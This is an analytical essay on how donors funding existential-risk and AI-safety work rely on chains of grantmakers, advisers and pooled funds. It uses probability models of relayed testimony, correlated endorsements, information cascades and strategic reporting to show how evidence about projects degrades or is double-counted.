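# What donors can know through intermediaries: evidence and deference in funding work on existential risk

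## How money for existential-risk work passes from donor to project

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, which now draws most of the private money. Philanthropy pays for a large part of the research, training and policy work that aims to reduce these risks, but donors seldom pick the projects themselves. They give through intermediaries, the people and organizations between the donor and the project. An intermediary can be a philanthropic adviser, a pooled fund that combines several donors' money, a grantmaker who investigates projects and recommends grants with other people's money, a regrantor who spends a funder's budget at their own discretion, or a referee who vouches for an applicant. Most of what donors know about a project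 therefore comes from the conclusions of these intermediaries.

### One gift, step by step

Suppose an engineer who has grown rich on company shares wants to give $1 million a year to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, but has never worked in it. Longview Philanthropy, an advisory organisation, takes an interest in advising donors at that level, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders that the grant platform Manifund keeps up to date. The engineer can examine who works at Longview, how they reason and what other clients think of them, but does not see the projects. Relying on the adviser in this way is a layer, a step in the chain at which someone relies on another's judgement instead of examining the project.

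The adviser may recommend particular grants or a pooled fund. Longview runs its own funds for donors who give over $100,000, and one of them, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Advisers also send clients to funds managed by others. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has advised donors on such funds. An adviser who recommends an outside fund is judging its managers, who become a second intermediary between the donor and the project.

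A grant investigator at the fund then examines the project. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. The investigator talks with a possible grantee, then writes a short note for senior colleagues and, if they agree, starts an investigation that typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The two sides discuss the planned work, the obstacles, and what the grantee would do with grants of different sizes. The investigator is gathering direct evidence, meaning evidence from the project itself: its outputs, staff, accounts, users and results.

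Applicants have a reason to present their work favourably, so grantmakers also ask the applicant's former colleagues, or neutral experts who can judge the output, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose main funder is Coefficient. A former colleague has direct evidence about the applicant, while an expert may have read the papers closely but know nothing about how the team works. Deference means adopting a conclusion because someone else holds it, without checking the grounds, as when a grantmaker accepts an expert's verdict on a technical argument they cannot follow. A grantmaker's independent judgement is the view they would have held on their own evidence, before counting what anyone else thought. In practice grantmakers combine the two, because experts disagree and the grantmaker has to judge whom to trust, which is often the main judgement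 they make.

Senior approvers review the grant next. At Coefficient, the investigator submits a fuller write-up and discusses it with the approvers, who usually decide within one or two weeks without asking the grantee for anything more. Since the write-up is most of what they see, approvers can catch a weak argument or an odd budget but cannot easily catch a fact that the investigator missed or left out. This review has recently become less extensive. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the organisation approved an initial $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

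Before a grant recommended by Coefficient is paid, a legally separate funding partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the Good Ventures Foundation, generally has to carry out legal due diligence and formally approve the payment. Over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient has conditionally approved have gone on to receive funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. The partner is checking legality, so its approval adds very little to the evidence that the project is good.

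The chain can be longer, because the "project" can be another intermediary. BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation for AI safety, and in 2025 Coefficient gave it $25.6 million in general support over three years. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, many of them small, with applications that take about 15 minutes. If the engineer's money went this way, there were four layers of reliance: the engineer relied on the adviser, the adviser on the fund, the fund's approver on the investigator, and the investigator on BlueDot's staff, the only people who looked at the person with the idea.

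Information about a project has to get back to the donor through the same chain. Coefficient does not ask for formal written reports by default. For most grants, the investigator checks in periodically by call or form, commonly every six months, and a renewal request starts a new investigation. The engineer hears what the fund and the adviser choose to pass on.

Donors can also take shorter routes. On Manifund, anyone can read a public proposal and fund it directly, or give to a regrantor, which puts only one intermediary between donor and project. Coefficient draws up "menus" of grants for donors who want to make each decision themselves, but it chooses the options. Most large donors take a longer route, for understandable reasons. A donor without the relevant expertise, such as an engineer, could not tell a promising research agenda from a hopeless one, and would see only one proposal at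 a time. 80,000 Hours, drawing on Alex Lawsen of Coefficient, describes a good grantmaker as able to compare five proposals for related problems. A donor who uses a grantmaker gives up direct evidence they would have struggled to interpret and relies instead on the judgement of someone who can interpret it.

### Why the results are hard to see

Delegation of this kind is ordinary. People who rely on fund managers or dentists find out fairly soon whether that was wise, but philanthropy lacks such a correction. Coefficient Giving (2025) observed that unprofitable companies eventually close and successful investors end up with more capital to invest, while nothing comparable moves charitable money towards those who use it well.

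The problem is extreme in work on existential risk. Extinction would be unique and irreversible, so nobody can learn from a series of past cases. Success means that a catastrophe did not happen, and Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that it is hard to credit any particular intervention with that. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the grants may have worked, they may have made no difference, or the world may just have been lucky.

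Funders therefore fall back on indirect indicators, and which ones they choose depends on what they already believe. For example, graduates of a training programme may go to work at a leading AI company. A funder who thinks cautious staff make such companies safer will count this as a success, while one who thinks the companies are the main source of the danger may count it as harm, even if both have the same complete and accurate direct evidence. People who run projects can also be unsure whether their work helps or harms. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the field, closed one of its core programmes because it seriously doubted whether the programme's effect had been good or bad, given the programme's opportunities to speed up AI progress.

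A grant's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the case of Alice, who receives a grant for a line of research that ten other teams are pursuing. If she had done something else, they might have found her results anyway, so the effect of the grant is much smaller than her list of publications would suggest. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Alice had been turned down, so grantmakers have to imagine it, and they may disagree.

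Delays also make it harder to tell what a grant achieved. Many of the people governments hired for their AI safety institutes had gained their experience in grant-funded fellowships and research programmes. Any benefit from those grants appeared years later and in another organisation. Some of the work is also confidential. Advice to an official or a legislator's office usually leaves no public record, and the people who know whether it made a difference may not be free to say so.

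Not all philanthropy works this way. Coefficient's work on lead poisoning aims to reduce blood lead levels, which a laboratory can measure. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the food safety authority acted, those levels fell by roughly 30%. For risks such as a bioterrorism catastrophe, Coefficient finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants less informative, and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers mostly use personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the outcomes of similar grants. The evidence at the start of the chain is therefore already largely judgement, and it will be a long time before events show whether that judgement was wrong.

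### How the intermediaries came about

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, the oldest institution in this history, in 2007 to research charities with measurable results and recommend the best to donors. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started the foundation Good Ventures. GiveWell and Good Ventures formed a partnership, later called Open Philanthropy, which became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). By then it had begun to fund work on AI risk, and it quickly became the main grantmaker in that field. One couple's fortune, allocated by one research staff, therefore paid for much of the field's early growth. By Campos and Schiff's count, Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants in the field by 2023.

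Other arrangements developed alongside it. EA Funds let smaller donors pool their money from 2017, under the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is part of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its Long-Term Future Fund made early-stage grants, many to individuals, until it closed in August 2026. The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview in 2018, and Open Philanthropy gave it early operating support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It has no conventional permanent grantmaking staff. In its S-process, part-time recommenders state how they would spend successive sums, and the funders choose how much money to allocate according to each recommender's preferences.

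In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programme areas into funds that any large donor can join. The new name marked its shift from the research arm of one foundation, Good Ventures, to an intermediary for many donors. Outside donors had already given more than $300 million, mostly to global health causes it recommended, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising*. In 2025 alone it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

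### How much money, and through how few hands

80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 shows the current scale of funding.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | How it places the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Own investigators, mainly for Tuna and Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Own staff; no open applications for AI safety |
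| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Advice to major donors, and its own funds |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Own staff, who seek out most grantees |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | A pooled fund with over a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Part-time recommenders |
| Seven smaller funders together | 32 | 138 | Various |

The rows total about $566 million for 2025, and 72% of that is Coefficient's. For 2026 they total about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share falls to 54% because the others are growing faster from a low base.

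These sums are rough. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, is Manifund's extrapolation. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under its "AI resilience" programme, but it had published no list of them by November. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is $351 million, for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's funds in a public database that omits some large grants, including $160 million to the new alignment research organisation Resolution.

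Some money also appears twice, because one funder pays another. A Coefficient grant to BlueDot counts in Coefficient's row and again when BlueDot passes it on. The Long-Term Future Fund put around $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer platform modelled on the S-process. Manifund does not think such repeats change the overall picture, and the known cases support this view. They inflate the small rows, so removing them would slightly increase Coefficient's share. Adding the funders missing from the table would reduce it.

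Funding is more concentrated than a count by organisation suggests, because Moskovitz gives through several of them. He provides most of the money Coefficient gives, is funding $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and helps fund Lightcone Commons. A project supported through all three has passed three sets of evaluators but may still depend heavily on his money.

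The number of people examining grants is also small. Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI teams, an average of over $20 million each for 2026 if the organisation reaches $1 billion.

### The money expected from Anthropic

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of giving tied to those shares. The company has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion, which the company would match with shares worth about $53 billion, both valued at $95 a share. The seven founders have promised 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the offer price, in pledges that Anthropic's securities filing describes as revocable and not legally binding.

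All of these amounts depend on Anthropic's share price. The shares reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, up from $73.85 eight days earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. At the record price, the company's fund and the employees' pledges with their match are worth about $201 billion in total, and the founders' share is worth about $165 billion. At the November low, the fund and the matched pledges were worth about $122 billion.

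No one knows how much of this money will go to existential risk. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the founders have not settled on recipients and that charities for global health and animal welfare are courting the same donors. Still, one per cent of the company's fund and the staff pledges would exceed everything in Manifund's 2026 column. The money will take time to arrive, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 and the founders face restrictions of up to a year. Shares in a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends gifts over time, can also stay there indefinitely because no rule sets an annual payout.

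Few of these donors will have time to investigate projects, and the intermediaries are preparing for them. Coefficient, which says that staff time is the main limit on its work, appointed a head of philanthropic advice in October 2026 to expand its service for major donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot, but he did not expect it to become overwhelmingly dominant. Astralis will not take money from these donors because it accepts none from major AI companies or their employees.

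## Theory: what a chain of reports loses and what repeated endorsements add

A small calculation illustrates how much evidence a chain of intermediaries can lose. Suppose a grantmaker sorts projects into good and bad and is right 80% of the time, for good and bad projects alike. The grantmaker tells a fund's managers, they tell an adviser, and the adviser tells the donor. Each relay has a 10% chance of flipping the verdict, because somebody forgets a caveat, reduces a mixed report to one word or misreads a note. These numbers are invented, and other values would change the speed of the loss but not its pattern.

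A report is right after a relay if it was right before and came through intact, or if it was wrong before and a second error happened to correct it. If the accuracy before the relay is *a*, the accuracy afterwards is 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*), so 80% falls to 74%. The grantmaker starts 30 points above the 50% accuracy of a coin toss, and each relay preserves 80% of the remaining margin, so the accuracy after *n* relays is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8^*n*.

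How much a report should change the donor's belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the project is good than if it is not. A favourable verdict heard directly from the grantmaker has an 80% probability if the project is good and 20% if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 4. If one project in five is good, the odds before any report are 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, so the direct verdict makes them even.

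| Relays | Accuracy of the report | Likelihood ratio | Donor's confidence after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 2.8 | 42% |
| 2 | 69% | 2.2 | 36% |
| 3 | 65% | 1.9 | 32% |

With more relays, the donor's confidence that the project is good falls towards 20%, where it stood before any report. This can change the donor's decision. Suppose a bad project does half as much harm as a good one does good, which is possible in a field where people are unsure whether their own work helps or harms. A grant is then worth making only if the chance that the project is good exceeds one in three. A favourable report meets that threshold after two relays but not after three, so the donor should act on it only in the first case.

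Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026) worked out the general case in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*. In their model, mistakes and deliberate distortions have the same effect if they occur at the same rate. They found that a person who knows the error rates can recover the truth by listening to enough independent chains, but the number of chains needed grows exponentially with their length. At a 10% error rate, each extra relay multiplies that number by roughly 1.6.

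Their main result concerns people who are slightly unsure about the rates. Suppose relays turn unfavourable verdicts into favourable ones 15% of the time and do the reverse only 5% of the time. After three such relays, a bad project gets a favourable report 47% of the time, compared with 65% for a good project whose relays are even-handed. After ten relays the order reverses, with 69% for the bad project and 53% for the good one. A donor who does not know how flattering the relays are cannot tell whether a favourable report reflects the project's quality or the relays' bias. Jackson and colleagues proved that when chains are long enough, this uncertainty prevents the donor from learning anything, however many sources there are. Funding chains usually have three or four layers, which is too few for this extreme result, but donors also rarely hear many independent reports on one project.

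### Whether testimony has to weaken

The table illustrates a general theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If an adviser knows about a project only through a grantmaker's report, nothing the adviser does with the report can increase the information it holds about the project. Shortening the report, translating its jargon or turning it into a score may still help the donor understand it. The theorem allows for all the original information to survive, and it does not apply to an adviser who has other evidence about the project.

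John Locke proposed a similar rule in the seventeenth century in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of a copy, however credible the witnesses, and Locke thought this sound for testimony in general. Each step away from the event weakens the proof, and "no probability can rise higher than its first original". Locke complained of people who thought an opinion grew more certain as more people repeated it, even when they all had it from one source. He also saw a similar problem in memory. People cannot keep all their proofs in view, so they rely on remembering that they were once convinced. A grantmaker renewing a grant two years after the first investigation may be doing the same.

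Philosophers of testimony have since found apparent counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes one from Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teacher who does not believe in human evolution teaches it accurately from textbooks, and the pupils come to know something their teacher does not. Similarly, a programme officer who thinks a line of research is pointless can pass on an expert's favourable review word for word, and the approver learns from it. The case refutes the idea that a hearer can never know more than the speaker, but it leaves Locke's ceiling in place, since the pupils' knowledge goes back to the people who did the science. Some philosophers therefore apply the knowledge requirement to the first speaker, who, in the version recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems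 of Testimony*, must know the matter in some way other than testimony. For a donor, this means that someone must have looked at the project directly.

Locke's rule also puts too much weight on how many times a report has been passed on. Professional memorizers handed down reports of the prophet Muhammad's words and actions for nearly a millennium, and the test of authenticity was to examine each link in the chain, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The reliability of the links can matter more than their number. In the calculation above, four relays with a 2% error rate each keep 85% of the grantmaker's margin over a coin toss, while a single relay with a 10% error rate keeps 80%.

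A donor has to decide which links in the chain to trust, and philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before believing someone. Reductionists say the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Their opponents say this asks too much, because a small child could then learn almost nothing from its parents, and a traveller could not trust a stranger's directions to a hotel. They hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have grounds for doubt.

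The reductionist demand looks more reasonable for donors than for travellers, because a traveller finds out within three blocks whether the stranger was right, while a donor may wait decades. The demand is also hard to meet. A donor who asks a fund manager about an adviser, and then another adviser about the fund manager, can end up relying on a circle of endorsements without having checked any of them. The donor can avoid this by testing intermediaries on things a donor can judge, such as whether their earlier predictions came true or whether they described a failed grant candidly.

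### When another layer is worth having

Donors have to compare the relayed report with their own judgment. If a donor is right 55% of the time without help, about 23% of the projects they pick will be good, against 20% of projects picked at random. Following the three-relay report raises the share to 32%, so the donor does much better by deferring, even though the chain has lost almost half of the grantmaker's margin.

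In general, if the investigator is right with probability *q*, the donor alone is right with probability *d*, and each of *n* relays has an error rate *μ*, delegation gives the more accurate verdict when (*q* − 0.5)(1 − 2*μ*)^*n* is greater than *d* − 0.5. With the numbers used here, that holds for up to eight relays. If bad projects do neither good nor harm, the intermediaries in a three-relay chain could spend 27% of the gift on their own work before the donor would do as well alone.

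If the donor's own errors are independent of the chain's, they can combine the chain's report with their own judgement by multiplying the likelihood ratios. A favourable three-relay report and a favourable view of the donor's own together give a confidence of 37%, about the same as a favourable two-relay report alone. So even a weak independent judgement is worth having, provided the donor forms it before hearing the recommendation.

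A new layer in the middle of a chain must also add enough accuracy to make up for what it loses. Passing on a verdict with a 10% error rate loses a fifth of its margin over chance, so an adviser who receives a 74% report must bring it up to 80% just to leave the donor no worse off. The adviser needs direct evidence to do this, and even then a yes-or-no answer can waste it. Suppose the adviser's own check is right 60% of the time. Whenever it conflicts with the 74% report, the adviser sensibly goes with the report, which is stronger. The donor then receives the same verdict as if the adviser had never checked, so the check is useful only if the adviser mentions it separately.

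Pooling several judgements can help much more. If an adviser asks three grantmakers who are each right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. One garbled relay to the donor lowers that to 82%, which is still slightly better than hearing from a single grantmaker directly.

Intermediaries also see many projects at once. Suppose the grantmaker is right 95% of the time about the half of projects with strong evidence and 65% of the time about the half with weak evidence, so the average is still 80%. Out of 100 proposals, the grantmaker will find 11 or 12 with strong favourable evidence, and about 83% of those will be good. A grantmaker with money for only a dozen grants can choose those. A donor who looks at one proposal at a time, and can't tell strong evidence from weak, cannot make that selection.

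### How much several endorsements are worth

The gain from pooling funders' judgments depends on their errors being independent, which is unlikely in a small field. Funders read the same papers, call the same referees and often trained in the same places. If they all overrate charismatic founders, consulting more of them will not correct the mistake.

A standard formula gives the loss. Suppose *n* funders give a project numerical scores, their errors have equal variance, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average error is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n* times the variance for one funder. With *m* independent funders it would be 1/*m* times that variance, so the *n* opinions are equivalent to *m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones.

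Five funders whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones. A sixth funder of the same kind adds 0.03, and the total can't exceed 1/*ρ*, or about 1.67, however many are added. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived results of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called such upper limits "remarkably low". An outsider whose errors were unrelated to those of the five would add one full independent opinion, if the donor gave it enough weight.

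A correlation of 0.6 is plausible. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite an exercise in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between opinions. Correlations between errors could be lower, because competent people agree partly because they are right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did measure errors, though its judges were language models. It reports a mean error correlation of 0.39 among the nine, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

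Broomell and Budescu also modelled why experts agree. Each expert in their model forms an opinion by weighting a set of cues and adding some random error. Opinions become more alike when experts use similar weights and when the cues are correlated, and this correlation has a large effect. Two grantmakers could disagree sharply about whether publications or references count for more and still back the same people, because applicants with good publications tend to have good references. Random error makes experts agree less, so a funder may often dissent because of careless judgment.

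Their model does give some support to seeking more endorsements. Adding a judge typically improves the combined opinion faster than adding a cue. A donor with five correlated opinions may still learn more by asking a sixth person, preferably from a different background, than by sending the five more material.

Donors' worst mistake is double counting, or treating the same evidence as new each time another person relies on it. *Combining Overlapping Information* addresses this problem for experts whose opinions depend on shared data. In the running example, a donor who treats five endorsements as independent multiplies the odds by 4 five times and becomes 99.6% confident that the project is good. If four of the five funders just adopted the first one's verdict, the donor should be 50% confident. If the funders' scores have normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.6, five equally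 favourable opinions justify about 66% confidence.

A second endorsement adds evidence that a project is good only if, given the first endorsement, it was more likely to come for a good project than for a bad one. Suppose a fund joins 70% of another funder's grants, choosing according to how much money it has left that month. Although the fund is selective, a donor learns nothing about quality from its choices. If the fund instead inspects the projects and drops those with doubtful results, its grants are evidence of quality.

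### How sensible funders can follow each other into a mistake

So far the funders have reached their views separately. When they act in sequence, each can see what earlier funders did, and copying can start even if everyone is careful and honest. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and their actions no longer reflect their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gave the standard model, which is easy to restate for grants.

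A project is equally likely to be good or bad. Funders consider it one after another. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and sees the earlier funders' decisions but not their reasons. A funder whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first funder follows their own evidence, so a grant shows that their evidence was favourable. If the second funder's evidence is also favourable, they fund too. If it is unfavourable, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and they toss the coin. The first two funders both fund a good project 59.5% of the time and a bad one 19.5% of the time, so two grants favour the project by a likelihood ratio of about 3. Unfavourable evidence from the third funder counts against the project by a factor of only 2.3, so after two grants the third funder makes the grant whatever their own evidence. The fourth funder therefore learns nothing from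 the third grant and is in the same position, as is every later funder. A donor who sees fifty more grants knows no more than after the first two.

If the first two funders disagree, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. When each funder's evidence is right with probability *p* = 0.7, this happens 21% of the time, and a cascade has started after two decisions the other 79% of the time. The cascade settles on the right choice with probability *p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)), or 75%, so later funders are only five percentage points more accurate than if they had ignored everyone else. If they had seen one another's evidence, a majority among the first 11 would have been right 92% of the time.

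Wrong cascades can also leave good projects unfunded. The 1992 paper gives the example of a journal referee who leans towards rejecting a manuscript after learning that other journals have rejected it. A funder may likewise lean towards refusing an applicant whom two others have refused, and a third refusal makes a fourth more likely.

A group of funders can do worse when a slightly better-informed funder decides first. In the 2021 survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues call such people fashion leaders. If every funder is right 70% of the time, the second funder tosses a coin when their evidence conflicts with the first decision, and the group ends up right 75% of the time. If the first funder is instead right 71% of the time, the second defers to the first, as do all the others, and the group is right only 71% of the time. This is a worry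 for a field where one funder supplies more than half of the money and has the largest research staff. The survey mentions an old remedy from the Talmud, according to which the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior so that the junior judges could not follow the senior ones.

Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar conclusion in 1992 with a different model, which the survey also describes. People choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which pays anything. Some have no information, and the rest have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, but they don't know which. Because a near miss earns nothing, people have reason to copy an earlier choice exactly, since it might be the right one. A donor looking for the one promising organisation among very many could, for the same reason, choose one that already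 has a backer.

### What a grant leaves out

Cascades arise in these models because a decision is a poor summary of what the decision-maker knew. In the earlier example, the grantmaker's evidence is strong for half of the projects and weak for the rest. A donor who hears only "fund it" should be 50% confident. If the grantmaker adds that the evidence is strong, the donor's confidence should rise to 83%, and if it is weak, fall to 32%. The grantmaker knew how strong the evidence was, but the verdict alone leaves this out, so the information is lost even before anyone passes the verdict on.

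Verdicts can also hide a conflict between the reasons behind them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on testimony, two detectives each report that exactly one thief robbed a restaurant. One is sure it was Steph and the other is sure it was Seth, but neither mentions a name, so the listener hears two people agree. Two funders might likewise support a training programme, one because it expects most graduates to join leading AI companies and the other because it expects hardly any to. A donor who only counts the endorsements will not notice that one of the funders must be mistaken.

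Funders can repair some of this loss by sharing their independent judgements. Each would write down the probability that the project is good, their main reasons and where their information came from before reading what the others wrote. If a funder changes their mind after the discussion, both estimates stay on the record. Later readers could then see that the third funder had doubts, which the grant alone would not have shown.

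The sources matter as much as the probabilities. If three funders name the same referee, a reader can count that referee only once. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2018) suggests that people who can trace how far messages have travelled should give less weight to those that have come further. Sharing probabilities and sources keeps private evidence from being wasted in a cascade, but it cannot make errors independent when everyone started from the same facts, so the ceiling of 1/*ρ* remains.

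### How well the models fit grantmaking

The relay model treats a recommendation as one bit of information, good or bad. Real approvers read a write-up and can question the investigator, so the error rate inside a single organisation may be well below 10%. The adviser's conversation with a busy donor is probably closer to the model. At a 2% error rate, three relays leave the report 77% accurate, and at 20% they leave it 56% accurate, barely better than the donor's own judgment. A donor can seldom tell which error rate applies. The starting figures are equally uncertain, since nobody can observe whether 80% of a grantmaker's verdicts about existential risk were right.

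Cascade theory assumes that funders choose between two actions, whereas grants come in many sizes. This helps in principle, because a large grant can signal more confidence than a small one. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their survey that when the choice is continuous, even small differences in evidence usually show up in what people do. Adding only a few options may make things worse, however. Suppose funders can also make a half-sized grant, and the loss from a mistake grows with the square of its size. If each funder's evidence is right 70% of the time, the first funder will choose the half-sized grant whether the evidence is favourable or not. Later funders learn nothing from that choice, so they all do the same. Small exploratory grants could have this effect in practice, and their size often reflects what the applicant asked for anyway.

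The basic model also assumes that one funder's decision does not change the value of the next funder's, which is often untrue of grants. Once a project has enough money, a further grant achieves less, so later funders have a reason to look elsewhere, which weakens herding. But if a new organisation needs several backers to survive, funders have a reason to support it when others do, even if they learn nothing from those others' decisions.

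In theory, wrong cascades are fragile. Later funders add no information, so one new piece of public evidence about as strong as a single funder's own evidence can be enough to end the cascade. Renewals and six-monthly check-ins could supply such evidence about whether a team delivers its work. They are much less likely to show whether the work reduced the risk, so a mistake about that could last.

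Another difficulty is that donors don't see most refusals. Jackson and colleagues show that when people pass on some messages more readily than others, the number that arrive is evidence, but only for someone who knows how many could have arrived. Two independent endorsements, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, raise a donor's confidence in a project from 20% to 80% if only two funders looked at it. If six looked and four declined on the merits, the donor's confidence should fall to under 2%. A donor who sees two funders' logos on a project's website cannot distinguish these cases without asking who else considered the project and why they declined.

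## Theory: how motives and approval rules change what is passed on

In the calculations so far, relays garbled reports by accident. People in a funding chain may also have reasons to slant what they pass on. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it but wants something slightly different. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain that an agent may recommend a project that is not the principal's best option because it brings the agent a private benefit, helps their career or takes less effort.

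A donor has this problem with a grantmaker. Both want to reduce existential risk, but the grantmaker may also want to avoid an embarrassing failure, stay on good terms with colleagues in a small field, or work on questions they find interesting. The grantmaker has the same problem with the people who run a project, who know how the work is going but whose jobs may depend on what the grantmaker thinks of it.

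Firms can ease the problem by paying for results, but only where they can measure those results. Aghion and Tirole cite the historian Alfred Chandler on General Electric in the 1980s. Its head office mostly left the managers of mature businesses alone and gave them strict budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where good performance was harder to define. Nobody can pay a grantmaker according to how much existential risk has fallen, so donors depend more on reports and on rules about who must approve a grant.

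### What a progress report can convey

Suppose the director of a funded project writes a progress report. The project's quality can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the director knows it. The funder wants next year's support, measured on the same scale, to equal the quality. The director wants the support to exceed the quality by a fixed amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the support given and the level they want. Writing the report adds nothing to the director's loss, and the funder cannot check it, so economists call it cheap talk.

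If the funder believed exact figures, a director with *b* = 0.05 and a project worth 0.50 would report 0.55. A funder who expects this subtracts 0.05, so the director reports 0.60, and so on until the figures convey no information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that the director can in effect report only a range within which the quality lies. Broad grades can be honest because the director could exaggerate only by claiming a whole grade higher, which may bring more support than even the director wants, such as a budget so large that the team would be bound to disappoint.

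The bias limits the number of grades. A funder who hears a grade assumes the project lies in the middle of that grade's range, and a director whose project lies exactly on the line between two grades must be indifferent between them. *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), derives the positions of the lines from these two conditions. Each grade must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the lowest of *N* grades has width *w*, the widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This total must equal 1, so *N* grades fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

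| Bias *b* | Most grades possible | Share of projects in the lowest grade | Share in the highest grade | Reduction in the funder's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2% | 26% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 13% | 53% | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 30% | 70% | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 10% | 90% | 27% |
| 0.30 | 1 | all | all | 0% |

At *b* = 0.05, the dividing lines between grades are at 0.13 and 0.47, and the funder responds to the three grades with support of 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A director whose project is worth 0.40 would like support of 0.45. The middle grade would bring 0.15 too little and the top grade 0.28 too much, so the director truthfully reports the middle grade. Once *b* reaches 0.25, only one grade is left, and the funder learns nothing from the report.

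The top grade always covers the widest range, so praise is less precise than an admission of trouble. Jiang also describes Morgan and Stocken's model of stock analysts, in which investors do not know whether an analyst shares their interests. In that model, bad news from the analyst is credible, but good news is not. A funder who is unsure of a director's motives is in a similar position.

Shading the report doesn't even help the director on average, because the funder allows for it and average support equals average quality. Both sides would be better off with more precise reports, so directors have a reason to offer evidence that a funder can check, such as accounts, published papers or the names of users. With cheap talk, a worse outcome is always possible, in which the funder ignores the reports. Directors then have no reason to make them informative, and the funder is right to ignore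 them.

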